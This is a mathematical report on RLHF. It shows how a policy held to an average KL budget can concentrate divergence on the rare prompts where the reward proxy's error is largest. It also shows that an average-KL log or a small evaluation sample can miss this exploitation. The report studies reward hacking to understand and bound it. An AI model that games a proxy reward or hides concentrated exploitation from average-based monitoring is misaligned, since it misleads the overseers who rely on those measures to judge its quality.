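# How a policy can spend an average KL budget on the prompts where its reward proxy is most exploitable

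## Proxy error and KL divergence, prompt by prompt

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model using a score rather than example text. The model receives a *prompt* $x$, such as a question or a request for code, and writes a response $y$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A separate system scores the response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model a *policy* and write it $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed model used for comparison, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Prompts come from a distribution $\rho$, which in the basic setting does not depend on the policy.

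The score is rarely the thing the developers care about. Usually it comes from a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Annotation noise and the randomness of training make that model an imperfect stand-in for what users prefer, as Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain. Call the score that training maximizes the *proxy reward* $\hat r(x,y)$, and the quality it stands for the *true reward* $r^*(x,y)$. The *proxy error* is the difference,

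$$e(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y).$$

In a production system described in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a revised prompt raised an automated judge's approval rate for a model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new rationales used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's precision at identifying defects did not change. This optimization changed only the prompt, but training the model's weights against the same judge could exploit the same error.

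If the proxy adds five points to every response on some prompt, it is badly calibrated there but still ranks the responses correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. It therefore helps to centre the error on each prompt by subtracting its mean under the reference policy, so that $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e(x,y)]=0$ for every $x$. If the expected error under the trained policy is then positive, training has added that much overrating.

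### Why training penalizes divergence

A policy that optimizes a flawed score hard enough starts to produce strange outputs. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and tidy mathematical reasoning that arrives at wildly wrong answers. As of 2026, most RLHF implementations counter this with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain the reasoning in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A reward model is most reliable on text like its training data, so a policy that stays near the reference should mostly encounter small errors. They cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which true quality began to fall once the KL divergence had grown too large.

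The KL penalty is also meant to limit language drift and catastrophic forgetting, the loss of skills the model had before (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., *A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025). *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can give better results.

### KL divergence in a two-response example

For a single prompt, the KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities, over responses from the trained one:

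$$K(x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\Big(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big).$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a hedged answer A and a confident answer B. The reference policy writes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and after training the policy writes each half the time. Then

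$$K(x)=0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx -0.29+0.80=0.51\text{ nats}.$$

If training had made the policy always choose B, the divergence would be $\log(1/0.1)\approx 2.3$ nats. More generally, making a response certain takes $k$ nats if its reference probability is $e^{-k}$, which is a useful way to interpret any KL figure. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not a true distance because it depends on the order of the distributions. Measured from the reference to the policy, the earlier example gives 0.37 nats.

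If the proxy overrates B by one point and scores A correctly, the mean error under the reference is 0.1, so the centred errors are $-0.1$ for A and $+0.9$ for B. The trained policy then has an expected centred error of $0.5\times 0.9-0.5\times 0.1=0.4$. Proxy error has therefore raised its average score by 0.4 points relative to the reference, at a KL divergence of 0.51 nats.

### From one prompt to the average, and from the response to its tokens

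A trained policy answers many prompts, and there are two natural ways to get one number for all of them. One is to average $K(x)$ over prompts. The other is to treat prompt and response as a single random pair and take the KL divergence between the two joint distributions. They agree whenever the prompt distribution is the same on both sides, because $\rho(x)$ cancels inside the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\pi\,\|\,\rho\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[K(x)\big].$$

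This is the chain rule for KL divergence with its prompt term equal to zero. So a limit on the joint divergence is the same condition as a limit on the average per-prompt divergence, not a stronger one.

The chain rule also works inside a response. A language model picks each token $y_t$ given the prompt and the tokens before it, $y_{<t}$, and the log-ratio of two products is a sum of log-ratios. Hence, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write it for a response of random length $T$,

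$$K(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

A lemma in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) gives the same decomposition. The expectation is over prefixes sampled from the trained policy, so each token is weighted by how often the policy reaches it.

Some published KL figures are sums over the response and others are means per token, and the two are easy to confuse. A mean of 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens adds up to 10 nats for the response. In training with a fixed coefficient $\beta$, a penalty on the sum has an effective strength of $\beta$ times the length, which favours short responses. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) recommends the per-token mean for that reason, and the training objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* likewise divides each response's sum over tokens by its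 length. However, dividing by length lets a long response drift far in total while its penalty per token stays small. The bounds on exploitable error below require the KL of the whole response, so $K(x)$ always means the sum.

Software that penalizes tokens one at a time can miss part of that sum. An early token affects which contexts the model reaches later, and therefore how much divergence follows. The gradient of the whole-response KL includes this effect. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that the gradient of a token-level loss reflects only the divergence at the current token. Tang and Munos conclude that token-level losses give at best a partial derivative of the whole-response KL.

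### The averaged constraint in standard use

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, states the alignment problem as a constrained optimization. In the notation used here, with $K$ for the budget, it reads

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\int \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\,d\rho(x)\le K.$$

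The integral over $\rho$ is the average of $K(x)$, so the single constraint covers the whole prompt distribution and no prompt has a limit of its own. Mroueh then uses the chain rule to write this constraint as one KL between joint distributions.

Most training code subtracts a penalty $\beta K(x)$ from the reward instead of enforcing a hard limit, and averages the result over prompts, which is how Shah and colleagues write the objective. Developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the measured KL near a target, which makes the penalty work much like the budget. Researchers also average over a corpus of prompts when they report KL for models that respond to prompts, as *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) notes.

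A budget of 0.1 nats on average sounds tight. All of the following policies meet it.

| Share of prompts on which the policy changes | $K(x)$ on those prompts | Average KL | Reference probability of a response the policy could make certain there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 nats | 0.1 nats | 0.90 |
| 10% | 1 nat | 0.1 nats | 0.37 |
| 1% | 10 nats | 0.1 nats | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 nats | 0.1 nats | about 1 in $10^{43}$ |

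In the third row, the policy is identical to the reference on 99 prompts out of 100. On the remaining prompt, it can always give a response that the reference would produce once in 22,000 attempts. A training log that records only the average KL would show 0.1 for all four policies.

Since $K(x)$ is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that at most 1% of prompts can have a divergence of 10 nats or more when the mean is 0.1. Spreading the divergence evenly can exploit a proxy more than concentrating it. A policy that used 0.1 nats on every prompt could raise a bad response's probability from 1 in 22,000 to about 2%, which would produce more bad responses in total than raising it to 100% on 1% of prompts. Concentrating is the better strategy when prompts differ in how much proxy error the policy can reach per nat.

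### How much error a nat can reach on one prompt

The size of the error available on a prompt depends on how the error is distributed over the reference policy's own responses there. The *log-moment function* summarizes that distribution:

$$\psi_x(\lambda)=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\exp(\lambda\,e(x,y))\big].$$

The exponential gives large positive errors a disproportionate weight, so one rare but badly overrated response can raise $\psi_x$ a great deal. For any policy with finite $K(x)$, and for every $\lambda>0$ at which $\psi_x(\lambda)$ is finite,

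$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e(x,y)\big]\ \le\ \frac{K(x)+\psi_x(\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

The left-hand side is the expected proxy error under the trained policy. On the right, $K(x)$ is how far the policy has moved on this prompt, and $\psi_x(\lambda)$ depends only on the reference policy and the error, so it is the same for every trained policy. The bound holds for every $\lambda$ and is tightest at the value that makes the right-hand side smallest.

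The proof takes a few lines. Define the *exponential tilt* of the reference policy, $q_\lambda(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\lambda e(x,y)-\psi_x(\lambda))$, which makes overrated responses more likely; subtracting $\psi_x(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q_\lambda)\ge 0$. Writing out the logarithm turns this into

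$$K(x)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e(x,y)]+\psi_x(\lambda)\ \ge\ 0,$$

and dividing by $\lambda$ gives the result. Equality holds exactly when the policy is the tilt $q_\lambda$. Mroueh obtains the same inequality from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, a standard variational expression for KL, and states it for the reward; nothing changes when the error takes the reward's place.

In the two-response example, where $K(x)=0.51$, the ceiling is 0.57 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.49 at $\lambda=4$. It is lowest at $\lambda=\log 9\approx 2.2$, where $\psi_x(\lambda)\approx 0.37$ and the ceiling is $(0.51+0.37)/2.2=0.40$. This matches the policy's expected error of 0.4. The bound is exact here because the even split between A and B is itself a tilt of the reference. The 0.37 is also the KL divergence in the opposite direction. This is an instance of a general theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, which states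 that the gain from a tilt equals the sum of the two KL divergences divided by $\lambda$.

For other policies the inequality is only an upper bound, and they can be far below it. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely responses, where the proxy overrates the second by one point. A policy that puts 70% on the first response moves 0.280 nats from the reference and has less error than the reference. Another policy moves only 0.013 nats, but its error rises because it raises the second response from 33% to 40%. The change in error therefore depends on the direction of movement as much as on its size. Training maximizes $\hat r$, not $e$, so how close a trained policy comes to the bound depends on how much the high-scoring responses to a prompt are also the overrated ones.

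### Light tails, heavy tails and the Gaussian case

The inequality gives an upper bound only if $\psi_x(\lambda)$ is finite for some $\lambda>0$. When it is, the error on that prompt is *light-tailed*. A Gaussian (normal) error is light-tailed because the probability of an error above $t$ falls faster than $\exp(\lambda t)$ grows, for any $\lambda$. When $\psi_x(\lambda)$ is infinite for every $\lambda>0$, the error is *heavy-tailed*. An example is an error that, before centring, exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for $t\ge 1$. An exponential grows faster than any power of $t$, so the expectation diverges however small $\lambda$ is. With this distribution, an error above 10 occurs once in a thousand responses, whereas under a standard Gaussian its probability is below $10^{-23}$. In the heavy-tailed case the inequality gives no upper bound, and Kwa and colleagues prove that none exists.

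If a model can produce only finitely many responses, its error has a maximum and is therefore strictly light-tailed. But Kwa and colleagues call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

For a Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma_x$ on prompt $x$, the log-moment function is $\psi_x(\lambda)=\lambda^2\sigma_x^2/2$, and the ceiling becomes

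$$\frac{K(x)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda\,\sigma_x^2}{2}.$$

The first term falls as $\lambda$ grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda=\sqrt{2K(x)}/\sigma_x$, at which the two terms are equal, and their sum is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e(x,y)]\ \le\ \sigma_x\sqrt{2K(x)}.$$

A tilted policy attains this ceiling. The ceiling also holds for any *sub-Gaussian* error, meaning one whose log-moment function is nowhere above the Gaussian one, though policies can't always attain it. Errors confined to an interval of width $M$ are sub-Gaussian with $\sigma_x=M/2$, so their ceiling is $M\sqrt{K(x)/2}$. Wahi derives the same expression for the average KL from Pinsker's inequality, which uses the KL divergence between two distributions to bound how much they can differ.

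Both averaged results assume the same error scale for every prompt. Mroueh proves the bound on one prompt and then integrates over prompts with a common $\sigma$, and Wahi takes a single width $M$ for the whole input space. With a common $\sigma$, the budget alone determines the ceiling on average error, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. But real proxies may be far noisier on some prompts than on others. At 2 nats, expected error is at most 1 point on a prompt with $\sigma_x=0.5$ and at most 6 on a prompt with $\sigma_x=3$, though both prompts use the same amount of the average budget.

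## The split of KL across prompts that exploits the most error

When the error scale differs between prompts, the ceiling on average error depends on how the KL is split across them as well as on the budget. Suppose the average KL budget is 2 nats and the proxy error is Gaussian on every prompt, with $\sigma_x=1$ on 99% of prompts and $\sigma_x=10$ on the remaining 1%. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) also models the error as Gaussian with a separate variance for each prompt, to study selection among sampled responses.

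A policy that uses 2 nats on every prompt can reach an expected error of $\sigma_x\sqrt{2\times 2}$, which is 2 points on an ordinary prompt and 20 on a rare one. If one prompt in a set of 100 is rare, the policy can take 0.01 nats from each of the 99 ordinary prompts and add the total of 0.99 nats to the rare one, keeping the average KL at 2. The ordinary prompts together lose about half a point of error, and the rare prompt gains about 4.5 points. Repeating the move keeps raising the average error for a while, but by less each time.

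### The allocation problem

Let the *exploitable error* $G_x(k)$ be the largest expected proxy error that a policy can reach on prompt $x$ with $k$ nats of KL. For light-tailed error,

$$G_x(k)=\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\le k}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e(x,y)]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\frac{k+\psi_x(\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

The inequality proved earlier shows that the left side can't exceed the right. Hu and Hong (2013) prove in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the two are equal. They study a decision maker who has an estimated probability distribution and wants to know the worst expected cost over all distributions within some KL divergence of it. The worst distribution is an exponential tilt of the estimate. In this report, the estimate is the reference policy and the cost is the proxy error.

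The tilt has one exception. Once $k$ is large enough to make the largest possible error certain, more KL adds no further error. Reaching that point takes 2.3 nats in the earlier example with a hedged and a confident answer.

Writing $\mathbb{E}_x$ for the average over prompts drawn from $\rho$, the most exploitative split of the budget solves

$$\max_{K(x)\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[G_x(K(x))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_x[K(x)]\le K.$$

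This optimization problem is easy because $G_x$ is concave. For a fixed $\lambda$, the expression $(k+\psi_x(\lambda))/\lambda$ is a straight line in $k$, and an infimum of straight lines is concave. So each further nat on a prompt adds at most as much error as the nat before it.

*Individually Conditional Individual Mutual Information Bound on Generalization Error* (2020) uses the same function to bound the gap between a learning algorithm's performance on its training data and on new data. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) combines the function's concavity with Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function's values is at most its value at the average. If all prompts have the same function $G$, the same argument gives $\mathbb{E}_x[G(K(x))]\le G(K)$, so a policy can gain from an uneven split only if the error distributions differ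 across prompts.

At the optimum, any two prompts that receive KL must have the same slope $G_x'(K(x))$. If they didn't, moving a little KL from the flatter curve to the steeper one would raise the average. To find the slope, let $\lambda$ be the value that attains the infimum at $k$. Raising $k$ slightly changes $(k+\psi_x(\lambda))/\lambda$ at the rate $1/\lambda$, and readjusting $\lambda$ has no first-order effect because $\lambda$ already minimizes this expression. Hence $G_x'(k)=1/\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the same on every prompt that receives KL.

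### One tilt strength for every prompt

A direct proof avoids the calculus of slopes and also gives the total. Average the single-prompt inequality over prompts, with the same $\lambda$ for all of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e(x,y)]\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[K(x)]+\mathbb{E}_x[\psi_x(\lambda)]}{\lambda}\ \le\ \frac{K+\mathbb{E}_x[\psi_x(\lambda)]}{\lambda}.$$

The first inequality is an equality when the policy is the exponential tilt $q_\lambda$ on every prompt, and the second is an equality when the policy uses the whole budget. It remains to find a $\lambda$ for which $q_\lambda$ uses the whole budget.

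Under the tilt, the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities is $\lambda e(x,y)-\psi_x(\lambda)$. The expected error is $\psi_x'(\lambda)$, because differentiating $\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(\lambda e)]$ gives exactly the tilted average of $e$. Averaging the log-ratio over responses from the tilt therefore gives

$$K(x)=\lambda\,\psi_x'(\lambda)-\psi_x(\lambda).$$

The derivative of this expression is $\lambda\psi_x''(\lambda)$, and $\psi_x''(\lambda)$ is the variance of the error under the tilt. So $K(x)$ starts at zero and increases with $\lambda$ on every prompt where the error varies at all. The average KL increases too, and in the Gaussian case exactly one $\lambda$ makes it equal to $K$. At that value,

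$$\max\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[G_x(K(x))\big]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\frac{K+\mathbb{E}_x[\psi_x(\lambda)]}{\lambda}.$$

This is the single-prompt formula with the log-moment function replaced by its average over prompts. If a positive share of prompts has heavy-tailed error, the average is infinite for every $\lambda$, so there is no ceiling.

Hu and Hong earlier gave a similar formula for a cost that is a sum of independent parts. The log-moment functions of the parts add up, and the same multiplier applies to all of them. For a batch of $N$ fixed prompts with independently sampled responses, the total error is such a sum, and the total KL is also a sum over prompts. Dividing their formula by $N$ gives the one above, with the batch in place of $\rho$.

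For small $\lambda$, $K(x)$ is approximately $\lambda^2/2$ times the variance of the error under the reference policy. The split of a small budget is therefore roughly proportional to error variance, even if the errors are not Gaussian. A prompt whose error has ten times the standard deviation of another's gets about a hundred times the KL.

### The two-group example

For Gaussian error the proportionality is exact. With $\psi_x(\lambda)=\lambda^2\sigma_x^2/2$, the solution is

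$$K(x)=\frac{\lambda^2\sigma_x^2}{2},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[e(x,y)]=\lambda\,\sigma_x^2.$$

The mean of $\sigma_x^2$ over prompts is $0.99\times 1+0.01\times 100=1.99$. Setting the average KL to 2 gives $\lambda^2=4/1.99$, so $\lambda\approx 1.42$.

| Split of a 2-nat average budget | $K(x)$, ordinary prompts | $K(x)$, rare prompts | Exploited error, ordinary | Exploited error, rare | Average exploited error |
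|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exploitative split | 1.0 | 100.5 | 1.42 | 142 | 2.82 |
| Equal split | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 20 | 2.18 |

Half of the budget goes to 1% of the prompts, and those prompts produce half of the exploited error. Compared with the equal split, the average error is only 29% higher, but the error on those prompts is seven times as high.

On ordinary prompts, the most exploitative policy has less error than the equal split, 1.42 points against 2. An evaluation on 50 randomly chosen prompts has a 61% chance of containing no rare prompts, in which case the most exploitative policy would look better despite its far worse failures on rare prompts.

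The average gain is modest because of the particular numbers in this example. For Gaussian error in general, the best split reaches $\sqrt{2K\,\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_x^2]}$ on average and the equal split reaches $\sqrt{2K}\,\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_x]$. Their ratio is the root-mean-square error scale divided by the mean error scale, which doesn't depend on the budget. If the rare prompts had $\sigma_x=100$, the ratio would be about 5 instead of 1.29.

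A gain of 142 points is 14 standard deviations above the reference mean, and a real proxy may not overrate any response by that much. If the error distribution has different tails, both the split and the gain change. A KL of 100 nats is less unusual than it sounds, since it averages 0.2 nats per token over a 500-token response.

### Why an ordinary KL penalty produces the split

Suppose for the moment that all responses to a prompt are equally good, so that differences in proxy reward are entirely error. Standard training maximizes

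$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta K(x)\Big].$$

Each term in the average involves only one prompt, so a policy that can behave differently on each prompt can maximize the terms separately. The best response distribution on each prompt is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$, which is the exponential tilt with $\lambda=1/\beta$. Because $\beta$ is the same on every prompt, $\lambda$ is too, and the resulting split is the most exploitative one for whatever average KL the policy ends up with.

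On each prompt, the policy should keep moving until another nat would raise the expected score by less than $\beta$. The objective includes no comparison between prompts and no search for weak spots in the proxy. In the two-group example, $\beta$ is about 0.71 points per nat. The gain from another nat falls to that rate after 1 nat on an ordinary prompt and after 100 nats on a rare one.

The optimal policy has the same form under a hard limit on average KL. Mroueh gives it as a tilt with one multiplier for the whole prompt distribution, chosen so that the average KL equals the budget. The tilt also uses the least KL to reach a given expected reward. *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) minimizes KL subject to a minimum expected reward and obtains a policy of the same form.

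With a separate limit on every prompt, the tilt strength has to vary. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) studies this version, in which each prompt's multiplier is set so that its KL equals the limit. For the equal split in the table, the multiplier is 2 on ordinary prompts and 0.2 on rare ones. A common multiplier gives a higher average reward for the same average KL when prompts have different reward distributions, as in the example (2.82 against 2.18). Yang and colleagues remark that researchers usually plot these two averages, and that their own optimum must dominate every other method on such a plot. That is true for a single prompt, but not when the plot averages over prompts whose reward distributions differ.

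Some methods split KL almost equally across prompts even when nothing requires it. *Best-of-$n$* sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. Mroueh shows that its KL divergence is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, with equality for continuous scores such as the Gaussian ones here. This value does not depend on how widely the scores vary, so choosing the best of 19 uses about 2 nats on every prompt, ordinary or rare. If the score were pure error, the expected error would be about 1.8 points on ordinary prompts and 18 on rare ones, a little below the equal-split ceilings of 2 and 20. Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ approaches the per-prompt optimum as responses grow longer, for a simplified model that picks each token independently and a reward summed over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends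 the comparison to models whose tokens depend on earlier ones.

The derivation assumes that the policy can tilt on each prompt independently. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update on one prompt also changes its responses to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured this effect in a small transformer trained on 64 single-digit multiplication questions. The automatic checker accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer on each question. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the network's accepted answers were wrong, averaged over questions. When each question had a different accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because updates from the questions that rejected a given wrong answer made that answer less likely on every question. When all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended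 at 16.0%, but results varied too much between runs to show a clear increase. With separate parameters for each question, the number of questions that shared a wrong answer made no difference.

This suggests that, compared with the optimal split, real training may exploit an error peculiar to a few rare prompts less and an error common to many prompts more. The formula is still an upper bound, since shared parameters only restrict which policies training can reach.

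### Tilting toward the proxy instead of the error

Responses to the same prompt usually differ in quality. The trained policy tilts toward the proxy $\hat r=r^*+e$, so it uses the most KL on prompts where proxy scores vary most, whether the variation comes from true quality $r^*$ or from the error $e$.

A pass/fail checker shows how tilting toward the proxy differs from tilting toward its error. The checker gives every response it accepts the same score, so tilting toward the proxy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Li and colleagues note that the proportion of wrong answers among accepted responses therefore stays the same as in the reference policy. Suppose the reference passes the check 10% of the time and a fifth of those passes are wrong, so 2% of its responses are wrong but accepted. Tilting toward the proxy until the policy always passes raises that share to 20%, whereas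 tilting toward the error would eventually raise it to 100%.

If quality and error are jointly Gaussian on each prompt, simple formulas describe what the tilt does. Let $s_x$ be the standard deviation of true reward under the reference policy, and $c_x$ the covariance between true reward and error. With $\lambda=1/\beta$,

$$K(x)=\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\big(s_x^2+\sigma_x^2+2c_x\big),$$

expected error rises by $\lambda(\sigma_x^2+c_x)$, and expected true reward changes by $\lambda(s_x^2+c_x)$.

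The two kinds of tilt are identical when all responses to a prompt are equally good. They are also identical if the centred proxy reward is the same positive multiple of the error on every prompt, since the multiple only rescales $\lambda$. They are close when error variance dominates on the exploitable prompts, as in the running example.

The table keeps the 2-nat budget and the same error scales, and varies what happens to true quality.

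| True quality of responses | $K(x)$, rare prompts | Exploited error, rare prompts | Change in true reward, rare prompts | Average change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on every prompt | 100.5 | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| $s_x=1$ everywhere, unrelated to error | 67.6 | 116 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| As above, but correlation $-0.5$ with error on rare prompts | 63.0 | 112 | −4.7 | +1.1 |

In the second row, the proxy greatly overestimates the policy's quality on rare prompts, but true quality still rises by a little over a point. A policy that used the same 68 nats to optimize true reward would have gained 11.6 points instead.

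In the third row, the overrated responses tend to be worse ones. True quality then falls by almost five standard deviations on rare prompts, but the average over all prompts still improves. True reward falls whenever $c_x<-s_x^2$, which means a correlation below $-s_x/\sigma_x$. Any correlation below $-0.1$ is enough on the rare prompts, but this can't happen on the ordinary prompts, where $s_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are equal. The noisier the proxy is on a prompt, the weaker the negative correlation needed for optimization to lower true reward.

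A high KL on a prompt is therefore poor evidence of exploitation by itself. A prompt with $s_x=10$ and $\sigma_x=1$ receives the same KL as one with $s_x=1$ and $\sigma_x=10$, if quality and error are uncorrelated on both. Nearly all the gain in score is real on the first prompt and error on the second.

Training that stops before the optimum also favours high-variance prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a prompt's gradient vanishes as the variance of its KL-regularized reward goes to zero, so the policy changes little on prompts where responses get similar scores.

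Some algorithms remove this preference. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several responses to the same prompt, and in its usual form divides their centred scores by their standard deviation. For pass/fail rewards, *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) derives the optimal policy's divergence to leading order when $\beta$ is large. If the initial policy passes with probability $p$, the divergence is about $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$ without the division, and $1/(2\beta^2)$ on every prompt with it. The paper computes the KL from the initial policy to the optimal one, the opposite direction to $K(x)$, but the two directions agree to that order. For Gaussian scores, the division gives an exactly equal split.

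The drawback of an equal split is that it enlarges small differences in score that may be mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when a learned reward model supplied the scores, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free.

### The looser bound from pooling all prompts

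An average KL budget is also a limit on the divergence between joint distributions of prompt and response. That suggests a shortcut: pool the errors from all prompts into one distribution and apply the single-prompt inequality to it. The log-moment function of the pooled error is $\log\mathbb{E}_x[\exp\psi_x(\lambda)]$, and the bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e(x,y)]\ \le\ \inf_{\lambda>0}\frac{K+\log\mathbb{E}_x[\exp\psi_x(\lambda)]}{\lambda}.$$

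In the running example, the numerator is $2+\log\big(0.99\,e^{\lambda^2/2}+0.01\,e^{50\lambda^2}\big)$. The bound is smallest near $\lambda=0.28$, where it is about 8.7 points. It is valid, but about three times 2.82, the most any policy can achieve.

Jensen's inequality explains the gap. The logarithm is concave, so for every $\lambda$

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\psi_x(\lambda)]=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log\exp\psi_x(\lambda)\big]\ \le\ \log\mathbb{E}_x\big[\exp\psi_x(\lambda)\big],$$

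with equality only if $\psi_x(\lambda)$ is the same on all prompts. Before averaging, the pooled version exponentiates $\psi_x$, which gives the most exploitable prompts far more weight than their frequency.

The extra weight comes from changing the mix of prompts, which a policy cannot do in the basic setting. The pooled bound is the exact maximum over *all* joint distributions within $K$ nats of the reference, including those with a different prompt mix. The maximizing distribution multiplies each prompt's probability by $\exp\psi_x(\lambda)$ and renormalizes. In the example, this raises the share of rare prompts from 1% to about 31%, which uses 0.8 of the 2 nats. The rest goes mostly to responses on the rare prompts, at about 3.8 nats each, and produces an error of about 28 points there. The pooled worst case therefore has many moderately exploited prompts, while the worst case a policy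 can reach has a few extremely exploited ones. Because $\rho$ is fixed, the policy cannot reach the 8.7 points, though they could become relevant for a policy that influences which prompts arrive.

Using one error scale for all prompts gives an even looser bound. The common $\sigma$ in Mroueh's bound would have to be 10 to cover the rare prompts, so the ceiling would be $10\sqrt{2\times 2}=20$ points on average.

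The same problem arises in robust decision-making. *Factored DRO*, by Mu, Chandak and colleagues, studies how to choose actions from past data when both the mix of situations and the rewards in each situation may change. It reports that one KL limit on both changes can make the chosen policy too conservative, and it sets a separate limit on each instead. Setting the limit on the mix of situations to zero corresponds to a fixed prompt distribution. The limit on reward changes applies separately to each combination of situation and action, so it resembles a KL limit on every prompt more than an average budget.

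## How the gain depends on the tails of the error

The ceiling under the most exploitative split, $\inf_{\lambda}(K+\mathbb{E}_x[\psi_x(\lambda)])/\lambda$, depends on the error only through its log-moment functions $\psi_x$. These depend on the whole upper tail of the error, so a policy may be able to exploit much more error in one proxy than in another, even if both have the same error variance on every prompt. Depending on the tail, concentrating the budget on a few prompts may raise the average error by a few percent, more than double it, or raise it without limit.

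### Gaussian error

With Gaussian error, the best split beats the equal split by the ratio of the root-mean-square error scale to the mean error scale. The mean of $\sigma_x^2$ is the squared mean of $\sigma_x$ plus its variance, so this ratio is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_x^2]}}{\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_x]}=\sqrt{1+\mathrm{CV}^2},$$

where CV is the coefficient of variation of the error scale, meaning its standard deviation across prompts divided by its mean. The earlier two-group example has a CV of 0.82 and a ratio of 1.29. The CV has to reach 1.7 before the best split doubles the average error.

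Real error scales probably vary more smoothly than that. If $\log\sigma_x$ is normally distributed across prompts with standard deviation $s$, the ratio is $e^{s^2/2}$. With $s=1$, about two thirds of prompts have an error scale within a factor of 2.7 of the median, the ratio is 1.65, and the noisiest 1% of prompts receive 37% of the KL. With $s=2$, the ratio is 7.4 and the noisiest 1% receive 95%.

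The ratio is also large when most prompts have no exploitable error. If a fraction $p$ of prompts has error scale $\sigma$ and the proxy is exact on the others, then $\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_x^2]=p\sigma^2$ and $\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_x]=p\sigma$, so the ratio is $1/\sqrt{p}$. Suppose $p=1\%$, $\sigma=1$ and the average budget is 2 nats per prompt. An equal split gives each prompt with exploitable error 2 nats, which produces an error of 2 points. KL on the other 99% gains nothing, so the best split gives each exploitable prompt 200 nats, which produces an error of 20 points.

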